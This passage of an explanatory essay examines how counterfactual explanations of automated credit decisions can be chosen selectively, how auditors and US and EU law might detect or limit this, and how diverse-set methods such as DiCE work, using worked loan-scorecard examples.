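The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and SHAP divides it into 6 for *A*₁, 6 for *A*₂ and 10 for *A*₃. *A*₃ has the largest share but never affects the decision, because the score is at least 1 whenever *A*₁ or *A*₂ is 1, and 0 when neither is. For example, if only *A*₃ changed to 0, the score would fall to 2 and the decision would still be positive.

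Someone who always reported the feature with the most weight could therefore report one that made no difference. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that counterfactual methods may be poorly suited to finding the central reasons, and would abandon the methods if so. But their complaint about the bank doesn't depend on a general measure of weight. They object that the bank left out the fact that being younger would have flipped the decision by itself.

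### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for searching through thousands of counterfactuals for a suitable one, which they argue resembles p-hacking. In p-hacking, researchers make choices that help them reach a statistically significant result, such as stopping data collection once they like the results or changing which variables they compare. If they test 20 effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding, assuming the tests are independent. A reader who sees only that finding will take it too seriously.

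An explainer can also keep searching until they find a convenient counterfactual. A company might look for counterfactuals that hide bias, or give a different one to each interested party. As with p-hacking, the explainer may not intend to deceive anyone. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that this kind of search is also encouraged by fitting explanations to what stakeholders want, which many researchers regard as good practice.

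The analogy with p-hacking holds for the hidden search, but the results of the search differ. A p-hacked effect may not exist, and other researchers can discover this by repeating the experiment. A valid counterfactual does flip the decision, and it will do so again if someone reruns the same model on the same altered case, even if the explainer looked at 5,000 others first. Replication therefore can't expose a selective explanation, because the false part is what the recipient infers about the features it leaves out.

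The analogy to p-hacking fits somewhat better when a complex model has an irregular decision boundary. A long search may find a combination of values that flips the decision even though most similar combinations don't. The explanation would be true of that one case but a poor guide to how the model treats other cases, much as a p-hacked result may hold only in one sample.

As a remedy, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh borrow preregistration from the social sciences. Researchers would record their method's assumptions and values in advance, then stick to the method even when a user doesn't like the counterfactual it produces. This would prevent a lender from picking a convenient explanation after each refusal. It would also make cherry-picking easier to detect, because others could compare the explanation with the declared rule. But a lender could preregister a rule that never mentions age, follow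 it faithfully and mislead every older applicant. Preregistration would help here only if someone read the rule and objected to it.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also say that this kind of hacking seems to be unique to counterfactual methods, but an experiment by Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggests otherwise. They simulated a firm that uses people's Facebook Likes to predict who is over 50 and should see an advertisement. One person it targeted was 34. The researchers ran SHAP five times to find the three Likes that mattered most for this decision, and only Paul McCartney was in the top three every time. Elvis Presley appeared in three of the lists, and Bruce Springsteen and William Shakespeare appeared in only some of them. Someone explaining the decision could have rerun the program until it produced a list they liked.

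SHAP estimates its weights from random samples, and with eight times as many samples the top three stayed the same. More computation doesn't reduce the number of valid counterfactuals. For the same person, removing any one of five Likes, including Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley and Leonard Cohen, would have stopped the advertisement.

### When true advice fails

A selective explanation can also harm someone who only wants to know what to do next. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation may not warn a borrower that changing employer to get a raise will reset her length of employment. If the lender mentions only her income and debt, she may not even know that it considers how long she has been in her job.

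The same thing could happen to the 62-year-old. Suppose 2 of his 7 points are for his years with his current employer. The lender tells him he would have got the loan with no debt and a permanent contract, which would have brought him to exactly 10. He pays off the debt and finds a permanent contract at another firm. He gains 3 points, loses 2 and ends up with 8. The lender's statement was true because it assumed that everything else stayed the same, but the applicant couldn't have known which other things mattered.

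In another example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower wants a loan only if the interest rate is low. The lender tells her that she would qualify with a higher income, but doesn't say that the loan would have a high interest rate. She may conclude that no better rate is available, although different changes might have got her one. A lender could choose which loan to explain based on its own profit.

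Going further than a counterfactual recommends can also backfire. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone with one year in her job who hears that she needs one more might wait four more to be safe, and end up in the less favoured group. This can't happen if the model is monotone, meaning that further change in a beneficial direction never lowers the applicant's chances.

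Without monotonicity, two changes that each work alone can fail together. Another model from Fernández-Loría and colleagues has this score:

*A*₁ + *A*₂ − 2*A*₁*A*₂ − *A*₁*A*₃ − *A*₂*A*₃ + 3*A*₁*A*₂*A*₃

They use it to criticise SHAP, but it illustrates this problem too. Imagine that the features are three marks against an applicant and that the lender refuses anyone who scores 1 or more. The applicant has all three marks and can remove any of them:

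| Marks removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Refuse |
| *A*₁ | 0 | Approve |
| *A*₂ | 0 | Approve |
| *A*₃ | 0 | Approve |
| *A*₁ and *A*₂ | 0 | Approve |
| *A*₁ and *A*₃ | 1 | Refuse |
| *A*₂ and *A*₃ | 1 | Refuse |
| All three | 0 | Approve |

An applicant who hears that removing either *A*₁ or *A*₃ would have been enough might remove both to be safe, and the lender would refuse her again. A real model could behave like this if, for example, it had learned that high earners who ask for very small loans often default. A higher income or a smaller loan might then get an applicant approved, but both together would not.

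The two original statements are still true, because neither is about making both changes. The Stalnaker–Lewis account also allows this: "if A had been true, C would have been true" doesn't imply "if A and B had both been true, C would have been true." An applicant could easily miss this, because following two pieces of everyday advice is usually at least as good as following one.

### Ranking the explanations

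Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply to Molnar that having several counterfactuals for one decision is "not necessarily problematic". They address the objection that multiple explanations are inconvenient because people prefer simple ones, whereas a method like SHAP in theory produces a single answer. They respond that a single answer is no advantage if it doesn't explain the decision, and that counterfactuals can be ranked by relevance to the recipient. An explainer who wants only one can report the top-ranked counterfactual.

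They tried this on the Facebook data, giving less popular pages a higher penalty because the shortest explanations often named obscure pages that the recipient might not recognise. For one person, the first explanation had consisted of pages about an experiment on six degrees of separation and the spelling of "they're", "their" and "there". With the new penalties, it consisted of *Star Trek* and a breast cancer awareness campaign.

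This answers the complaint about inconvenience well. Most people would find the second explanation easier to follow, and the search can produce it automatically. But a page's popularity doesn't show how much it influenced the prediction, and someone who saw only one of the two explanations would get a very different idea of why the firm had targeted her depending on which one she saw.

Relevance also depends on who the explanation is for. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest comparing a refused applicant with the average borrower when explaining the decision to an investor or a manager, and with similar approved applicants when explaining it to the applicant. For the man with 15 explanations, the second comparison left only one, that his income was $32,926 lower than expected. The loan amount was no longer an explanation, because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts. Both comparisons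 are reasonable, but they lead to different beliefs about what he would have had to change.

For the 62-year-old, ranking counterfactuals by the number of changes puts age first, while ranking them by what he can change leaves age out. The lender can defend either as a ranking by relevance. If it sends him only the top result, he still can't tell what the ranking excluded, and he may take the omission of his age as evidence that it didn't matter.

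## Can auditors or legal rules prevent selective explanations?

An applicant who receives one explanation can't compare it with those the lender left out, and if the advice works, she may never have reason to complain. In a story from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, by James Hinns and colleagues, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob also knew the model would have approved her if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations with few changes, so by his own standard he should have given her that explanation instead.

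Alice can't discover this on her own. An auditor with access to Bob's software might be able to, or the law could require Bob to tell her more.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues compare the reported explanation with everything the explainer's procedure could have produced. The procedure consists of a set of models ℱ, a set of explanation methods 𝒜, and a utility function *u* that scores each explanation. If *A*(*f*, *x*) is the explanation that method *A* returns for model *f* and case *x*, the admissible explanation space is

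ℰ(*x*) = {*A*(*f*, *x*) : *f* in ℱ, *A* in 𝒜}

For a single fixed model, ℱ contains only that model, so all the variety in explanations comes from the methods. A program that uses random numbers counts as a separate method for each seed, because each method must return exactly one explanation per case. The utility function ranks the explanations, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and reporting any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picking.

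Suppose the lender with the points system has found all four subset-minimal explanations for the 62-year-old and has said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. Age alone ranks first, so the lender is cherry-picking if it tells him about his debt and contract instead, whether it wanted to hide the role of age or to give him advice he could use.

The definition of cherry-picking assumes that someone fixed a sound ranking before seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues say that soundness depends on the task, but they don't address whether a ranking is fair. As with preregistration, a lender could therefore declare a rule that ranks explanations involving age last, and following that rule would not count as cherry-picking.

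A lender can also avoid the accusation by using a poor search method. The admissible space contains only the explanations that the chosen methods return. If the lender's program never finds the explanation about age, an explanation that changes two features can rank first even under a rule that prefers the fewest changes.

### Five candidates and two winners

Hinns and colleagues illustrate the definition with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. A model refuses her a loan, and the procedure finds five valid counterfactuals:

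| Case | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | – | – |
| *e*₁ | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| *e*₂ | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| *e*₃ | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| *e*₄ | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| *e*₅ | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

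If the utility function rewards sparsity, *e*₁ scores highest because it changes only two features, and reporting any of the other four would be cherry-picking. One of those two features is her gender, which the lender would prefer not to mention. (In the paper, the lender picks *e*₄ for this reason, but *e*₄ changes her gender too, so this must be a mistake for *e*₂ or *e*₃.)

The lender can get around this by announcing a different utility function after seeing the candidates. The last column gives the straight-line distance, with income and age each scaled so that the full range in the table counts as 1. A €10,000 raise, five years of age, a new gender and a new contract therefore all count equally. The distance of *e*₃ is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, and that of *e*₁ is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044. Since *e*₃ now has the smallest distance, the lender can report it as the closest counterfactual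 without mentioning gender.

Distance is a standard criterion, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance", where the lender withholds part of its real procedure, or reports it selectively, so that a cherry-picked explanation appears to follow the rules.

The result also depends heavily on details that an auditor might not think to question. If the lender added up the changes instead of squaring them, *e*₁ and *e*₃ would tie at 1.3. If its software had never generated *e*₂ and *e*₅, ages in the table would range only from 30 to 32, and one year would count as 0.5 instead of 0.2. The distance of *e*₃ would then rise to 1.12, and *e*₁ would rank first. Whether the applicant hears about her gender therefore depends on the presence of *e*₂ and *e*₅, even though neither comes close to first place in either ranking.

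### An auditor with the code

Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect with different levels of access. They used the Adult census data and a random forest, and generated counterfactuals with the random version of DiCE. It replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another training record, then tries two features, then three, until the decision flips.

An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the seeds and the stated utility function. In the test, Bob runs DiCE with ten seeds for each case and secretly avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. If he claims to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor can rerun the program and see that he often reported one further away.

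He is harder to catch if he claims to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. In the first ten cases, no available explanation had fewer changes than his, so the auditor found no discrepancy. In the first 100, she found eight cases in which another explanation had fewer.

At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would have a 43% chance of finding no discrepancies. She would need to check about 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An applicant has only her own case, so she would probably find none even with full access.

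Many explanations tie on the number of features they change, so Bob can usually find one that avoids the sensitive features without adding changes. The auditor in this example compares only the number of changes. She might catch him more often if he also had to declare in advance how he breaks ties. Ignatiev and colleagues found such ties to be common, so a rule based only on sparsity leaves many explanations to choose from.

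An audit that finds no discrepancy doesn't prove that Bob is honest, because he may have tried other seeds, settings or methods and left them out of his report. For example, the random-order program with pruning reports age alone to the 62-year-old half the time. A lender who reruns it up to five times, stopping when the result doesn't mention age, will succeed in 31 cases out of 32. If the lender then reports only the last seed, the auditor will get the same explanation when she reruns the program with that seed.

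### Without the seeds or the model

An auditor often has access to only part of the procedure. To test whether she could still detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE on the same 500 cases with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search. They did this once with all features available and once with the sensitive features excluded, for 200 runs in total.

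In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, even though it had fewer ways to flip the decision. DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, so excluding some features can steer it away from useless changes. Distance and plausibility also varied a lot with the seeds, and different versions of DiCE differed more from each other than runs of the random version differed among themselves.

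These results show that an auditor can't expect a cherry-picked explanation to look worse. They don't rule out an effect from the restriction, since the restricted run had the lower average in only a quarter of the pairs. An auditor who could compare many restricted runs with many unrestricted ones would probably see a difference, but a provider may show her only one run.

An auditor who suspects that a lender avoids mentioning a feature could count how often its explanations include that feature, which may be a better check than averaging sparsity, distance and plausibility. If 20 applicants had the same details as the 62-year-old, the random program, if run honestly, would mention age to about ten of them. The chance that it would mention age to none of them is about one in a million. The auditor would need enough access to work out how often the feature should appear, and the test wouldn't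 expose a lender who had declared that it leaves out features people can't change.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the explanations. This might happen if refused applicants or journalists collected the letters a bank sent out. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if nothing limits the models, the methods or the utility function. If every conceivable method is allowed, one of them returns the reported explanation whatever the model does, so every explanation is admissible. To clear the bank, the auditor would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks higher, and she has no general procedure for doing so.

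The proof's assumptions are extreme. A real lender uses one model and a few methods, and computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible explanations is usually finite. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that confirming that the reported explanation ranks first may still require checking an enormous number of alternatives, while finding a single better one is enough to show that it doesn't.

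Access to the model makes the task much easier for some types of model. Ignatiev and colleagues counted every counterfactual with the fewest changed features for most of their tree-ensemble predictions. If a rule required lenders to report the explanation with the fewest changes, an auditor could often work out the right answers without the lender's search program, and the lender couldn't use a poor search as an excuse. The rule would still have to specify how to choose between tied explanations.

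Auditors can sometimes find a collection of explanations suspicious without access to the model. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, in which each feature always pushes the score in the same direction. If it tells one applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, and another that he would have got it with a lower income, at least one of the bank's claims is false. Hinns and colleagues generalise this using the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. If the explanations together imply a more complicated pattern than the type of model the bank says it uses can produce, they didn't all come from such a model. The test can expose a false claim about the procedure, but a bank whose selected explanations all fit its scorecard will pass.

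### When the provider benefits

Someone debugging their own model has good reason to look at all the counterfactuals they can find, but a lender facing a complaint has less reason to do so. *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. It argues that most situations in which people demand explanations are adversarial. Because explanations produced after the fact are so ambiguous, the provider can choose one that suits its own interests, and the paper concludes that such explanations can't achieve the aims of transparency laws.

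Lending is partly cooperative, though. A bank makes money from good customers, so it may be glad to tell someone how to qualify. Bob's advice to Alice on how to qualify was honest, and it worked. Their interests differed on whether she should learn that the model treated women differently, because that could have led to a lawsuit against Bob. So a lender can be a reliable source of recourse, meaning changes that would get a person a better decision, even if people can't rely on it to reveal grounds for a complaint.

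In *Manipulation risks in explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) describe how a provider can benefit from disagreement between explanation methods, either by altering the model or its data or by influencing the explanation directly. Choosing a convenient counterfactual is a direct influence on the explanation, and probably the easiest manipulation to carry out, because the provider doesn't have to change the model or say anything false. Goethals and colleagues call for standards, audits and rules on how explanations are produced, to limit providers' freedom to tailor them.

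Hinns and colleagues also favour fixing the procedure in advance over detecting cherry-picking later. They want developers to let users control every random seed, and providers to disclose all settings and the amount of computation used. Providers should give that amount in search steps, since a time limit produces different results on different computers. Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and also try other seeds.

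They suggest that the provider either declare a list of seeds beforehand or use a protocol that combines the results of several seeds. For example, a bank could use the application number as the seed, which would stop it from rerunning the program until it liked the result. Two applicants with identical finances might still get different explanations, but the bank would not choose which explanation each received.

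Their most ambitious proposal is for regulators to set shared standards for each field, covering model types, methods, the utility function and report format. In banking, lenders would lose most of their freedom to choose a convenient ranking. The regulator would then have to choose between short explanations and actionable ones, which would determine whether the 62-year-old's explanation mentions his age.

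### Principal reasons in American law

American law already regulates which reasons a lender must give for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a lender who refuses credit to a consumer must state specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that used a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders usually give about four at most.

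These reasons need not be counterfactuals. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time or how much longer would be enough. The 62-year-old could receive a letter that lists age, income, debt and contract. He would learn that age counted, which a selected counterfactual might hide. But he wouldn't know that being under 60 would have been enough by itself, or that otherwise he needed any two of the other three changes.

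The regulation also leaves the lender some choice over what counts as principal. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and allows others that give substantially similar results. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average of applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. With some invented averages, the results for the 62-year-old might be as follows:

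| Factor | Points below those who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Income | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Debt | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Contract | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A lender who gives two reasons would report age and debt under the first method, but income and debt under the second. Age drops out because many of the lender's applicants are over 60 and score as badly on it as this applicant does. If the lender gives all four reasons, the choice of method makes no difference. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. A neural network has no such scores, so the lender would first need a method like SHAP to divide the result among the features. Even then, the feature with the largest share may make no difference to the decision.

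A single counterfactual would satisfy Regulation B only if it happened to include every principal reason. Telling the 62-year-old only about his debt and contract would almost certainly be insufficient if the lender's own method ranked age first. Telling him only about his age could also be insufficient, since his debt may be a principal reason too.

An American lender couldn't legally use this scorecard on the 62-year-old. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for it as the most favoured younger group. This lender gives three extra points to people under 60 and none to him. If the letter lists age as a reason, he has evidence that the lender broke the law, but an explanation about his debt and contract would hide the violation.

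The 65-year-old in Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example is in a similar position. A scoring model can't count his age against him, but a lender who assesses applications individually may consider how long he has until retirement and whether his income will cover the loan. The lender would then have to connect his age to his finances instead of rejecting him for being 65.

American lenders must still give the principal reasons for refusing someone, but some of the guidance on that duty has been withdrawn. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders who use artificial intelligence or complex models that they couldn't simply tick reasons on its sample form if these didn't accurately describe why they had refused someone. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, together with an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). In the same notice, it announced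 that it would cut its enforcement back to what the law requires. The official interpretation still requires accurate reasons, so lenders can't defend inaccurate ones by pointing to the sample form, though the withdrawal probably made a federal investigation less likely.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the core changes, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. For someone who wants to contest a refusal, the most important change is that Regulation B no longer imposes liability for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. If an applicant learns from a letter that her postcode counted against her, she can no longer use Regulation B to contest the refusal just because the postcode rule excludes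 more people of her race. She would have to show that the lender designed or used the rule as a stand-in for race, intending to disadvantage people.

The amended interpretation took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court to review the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The lawsuit concerns three protections that the CFPB removed or narrowed.

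### The European right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. That right was still in dispute when Wachter and colleagues wrote. It applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

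The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. It told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand the refusal. An expert for the court in Vienna thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the agency's answer.

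The Court of Justice took a different approach, requiring the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let them respond to the decision and contest it.

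The judgment also describes something like a counterfactual explanation. The national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data "would have led to a different result". The judgment doesn't specify how many variations the person should be told about. "To what extent" could refer to one change that would have flipped the decision, or to how much each piece of data mattered.

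A lender might cite this sentence to defend giving a single counterfactual. That defence looks weak for the 62-year-old if the counterfactual mentions only his debt and contract, because he wouldn't know that the lender had used his age and so couldn't contest that part of the decision. But the explanation must also be concise, which rules out sending someone thousands of counterfactuals. A short letter that named all the data the lender used and gave a few examples of sufficient changes would fit the judgment better than one counterfactual or thousands. However, the Court has not ruled on that question, and a national court might accept less.

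For a simple points system, the lender could also send the applicant its table of points, which isn't a complex formula. He could then work out all four explanations himself. A lender would probably object that the table is a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that in such a dispute the company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

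This procedure could make selective explanations easier to uncover, because a judge or regulator may see the scorecard even if the applicant doesn't, but someone has to bring a case first. The woman in Vienna had good reason to, because one company had refused her a €10 contract over her credit and another had then told her that her credit was very good. An applicant who received a true and sensible explanation about his debt and contract would have no such contradiction to point to.

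Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even when a human makes the final decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and the Act's rules take effect in stages, so someone refused by a fully automated system in 2026 has a surer claim under the GDPR.

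One selected counterfactual would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it. It may also omit a main element of the decision, as the explanation about debt and contract omits the 62-year-old's age. But Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", so a lender could dispute whether his age was one.

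## Does giving a diverse set remove the need to choose?

A lender that reports one counterfactual has to guess what the applicant needs. It rarely knows whether the 62-year-old could more easily raise his income or find a permanent contract, and it may not know whether he wants advice or grounds for a complaint. If it reports several counterfactuals, he can pick the one that suits him.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a loan applicant who hears only that she should change her house rent. She learns nothing about other ways to get the loan or how hard they would be. Studies of search engines and recommender systems had found that people benefit from varied results, and Mothilal and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of counterfactuals. Chris Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors,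 had already published a method for finding diverse counterfactuals for linear models, which repeats the search and excludes the results it has already found.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a program returning one counterfactual has to weigh its quality criteria against each other, and that researchers rarely justify how they do this. Laugel's team combined two criteria, closeness to the original case and the density of real data around the counterfactual, in several ways, including a weighted sum, the closest point in a dense region, and the densest point within a limited distance. For the same case, these combinations produced counterfactuals scattered across the data. An applicant could hardly say in advance which combination she wants, but she may recognise a suitable explanation when she sees it.

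### How DiCE builds a set

DiCE is the program that Mothilal and colleagues developed. It searches for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ at the same time and tries to minimise this score:

(1/*k*) Σᵢ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − *λ*₂ det(*K*)

The yloss term penalises counterfactuals that don't flip the decision. Wachter's formula penalises any gap between the model's score and a target, whereas this penalty falls to zero once the score passes the decision boundary by a fixed margin, which is an approval probability of about 73% in the published formula. The term therefore pushes counterfactuals a little past the boundary but not towards near-certain approval, which would take larger changes.

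The second term is the average distance between the counterfactuals and the applicant. For numerical features, DiCE can use Wachter's MAD-weighted distance. For categorical features, the distance is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. In both cases, DiCE averages over the features.

The last term measures diversity. *K* is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

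*K*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ))

An entry is 1 if two counterfactuals are identical and gets closer to 0 as they move apart. DiCE takes the determinant of this table, a single number that is 0 if two of the counterfactuals are the same and close to 1 if all of them are far apart. For two counterfactuals at distance *d*, the table has 1 in two opposite corners and 1/(1 + *d*) in the other two. Its determinant is the product of the first two entries minus the product of the others:

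det(*K*) = 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)²

This gives 0.75 for *d* = 1, 0.889 for *d* = 2 and 0.938 for *d* = 3, so separating two near-duplicates raises the score much more than moving two different counterfactuals further apart. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) turns the same measure into a penalty, 1 − det(*K*), and adds it to penalties for distance, number of changes and implausibility.

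The lender with the points system has four subset-minimal counterfactuals to offer: {age}, {income, debt}, {income, contract} and {debt, contract}. If the distance between two of them is the number of features on which they differ, the possible combinations of two are as follows:

| Combination | Distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| {age} and any of the others | 3 | 0.938 |
| Any two that don't include age | 2 | 0.889 |

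Mothilal and colleagues set *λ*₁ to 0.5 and *λ*₂ to 1. The counterfactuals in the first row change 1.5 features on average, so their score is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.938 = −0.188, if all of them clear the margin for approval. The score for the second row is 0.5 × 2 − 0.889 = 0.111. Lower is better, so the applicant would be told about his age and one other option. The formula doesn't determine which other option, because the three candidates tie.

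Counting features is a simplification, though. DiCE averages distance over the features, so with four features every distance shrinks to a quarter of its size, and this changes the result. Pairing {age} with a two-change set now scores −0.486, but pairing it with {income, debt, contract} scores −0.500, which is better because lower scores win. Any two of those three changes would have been enough. The third is included only because it moves the second counterfactual further from the first. DiCE has a clean-up step that undoes small unnecessary changes, but Mothilal and colleagues apply it only to continuous features. A diverse set can therefore include counterfactuals with more changes than a person needs to make.

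We can't use the determinant to choose how many counterfactuals to show either. If we count features again, its highest value is 0.938 for two of the lender's counterfactuals, 0.806 for three and 0.657 for all four. The value falls as the set grows, even though the applicant learns more from all four than from any two, so someone has to choose *k* beforehand.

### What the diversity term achieved

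Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. Methods without a diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures as more counterfactuals were requested. On the Lending Club data, DiCE's ten counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those from the other methods. They were also further from the original case, because DiCE searches a wider area.

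The researchers then used an indirect test of whether the sets would help someone understand the model. They trained a simple classifier on only the original case and its counterfactuals. It gave each new case the decision of the nearest example, roughly as a person might extrapolate from a few examples. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 0.44 for cases close to the original. LIME, a method that approximates the model with a simple linear one, scored 0.19.

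However, counterfactuals from the methods without a diversity term did about as well in this test, except on the Lending Club data. Results improved quickly with the first few examples, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough for the simple classifier. The test is therefore stronger evidence for giving more than one counterfactual than for making them diverse. It is also only a stand-in for tests with people, which the next section discusses.

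Many of the counterfactuals were also impossible to follow. Among those that changed a person's education, over a third were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of all the counterfactuals replaced their degree with a lower one. Mothilal and colleagues filter these out afterwards, using rules that a domain expert has to supply.

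### When the set leaves out age

DiCE lets the user name features that must stay fixed. If the 62-year-old or the lender marks age as fixed, only the three two-change counterfactuals remain. Every pair of these has a determinant of 0.889, so the pairs tie, and each pair covers all the features he can change.

This is better advice than a single counterfactual, because he still has an option if he can't get a permanent contract. But he learns no more about the role of his age than he would from one counterfactual that left it out. He may even be more confident that his age didn't matter, because the lender seems to have covered every possibility.

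Mothilal and colleagues have a real example in which this would matter. Their model predicts that a black woman over 45, with a felony charge and ten prior offences, will reoffend. DiCE found four ways to reverse the prediction:

| Counterfactual | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | She is white |
| 2 | No prior offences, and she is male |
| 3 | No prior offences, and she is Hispanic |
| 4 | Nine prior offences, and the charge is a misdemeanour |

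They point out that she can't change her race, but that a counterfactual that changes it raises questions about racial bias in the model. They also expect that, in practice, users or experts will tell DiCE which features can't change. If race and sex were fixed, only the fourth counterfactual would remain. DiCE would look for replacements, but none of them could show that being white would have been enough.

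A lender could avoid this by running the search twice, once allowing every feature to change and once allowing only those the applicant can change. The first set would help him understand and contest the decision, and the second would tell him what to do next. Giving both sets would double the length of the explanation, and the lender would have to label them clearly so that he doesn't mistake the first for advice.

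### Keeping every counterfactual that no other beats

DiCE needs weights for distance and diversity before it starts. In 2020, Dandl, Molnar and two colleagues proposed a method that postpones the weighing. *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on software that includes the method, describes how it works. The method treats validity, distance, number of changes and plausibility as four separate goals. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidates, repeatedly varies them and keeps the better ones. It also favours candidates that differ from the rest, both in their results on the four goals and in their features. It returns a Pareto set, the candidates it found that no other candidate dominates.

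The effect on the 62-year-old depends on the criteria. Here are his four options with invented figures for how far each altered case is from the nearest real applicant:

| Changes | Number of changes | Distance from a real applicant |
|---|---|---|
| {age} | 1 | 0.4 |
| {income, debt} | 2 | 0.1 |
| {income, contract} | 2 | 0.3 |
| {debt, contract} | 2 | 0.5 |

Only {age} and {income, debt} remain. An applicant with no hope of a raise would then receive nothing he can use, since he can't change his age. {debt, contract} would have suited him, but it is excluded because {age} beats it. If the lender first rules out age, {income, debt} beats both of the others and is the only option left. If the lender also adds the amount of extra income as a third criterion, {debt, contract} returns because it requires none. The choice of criteria determines which explanations he receives, even though nobody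 has assigned any weights.

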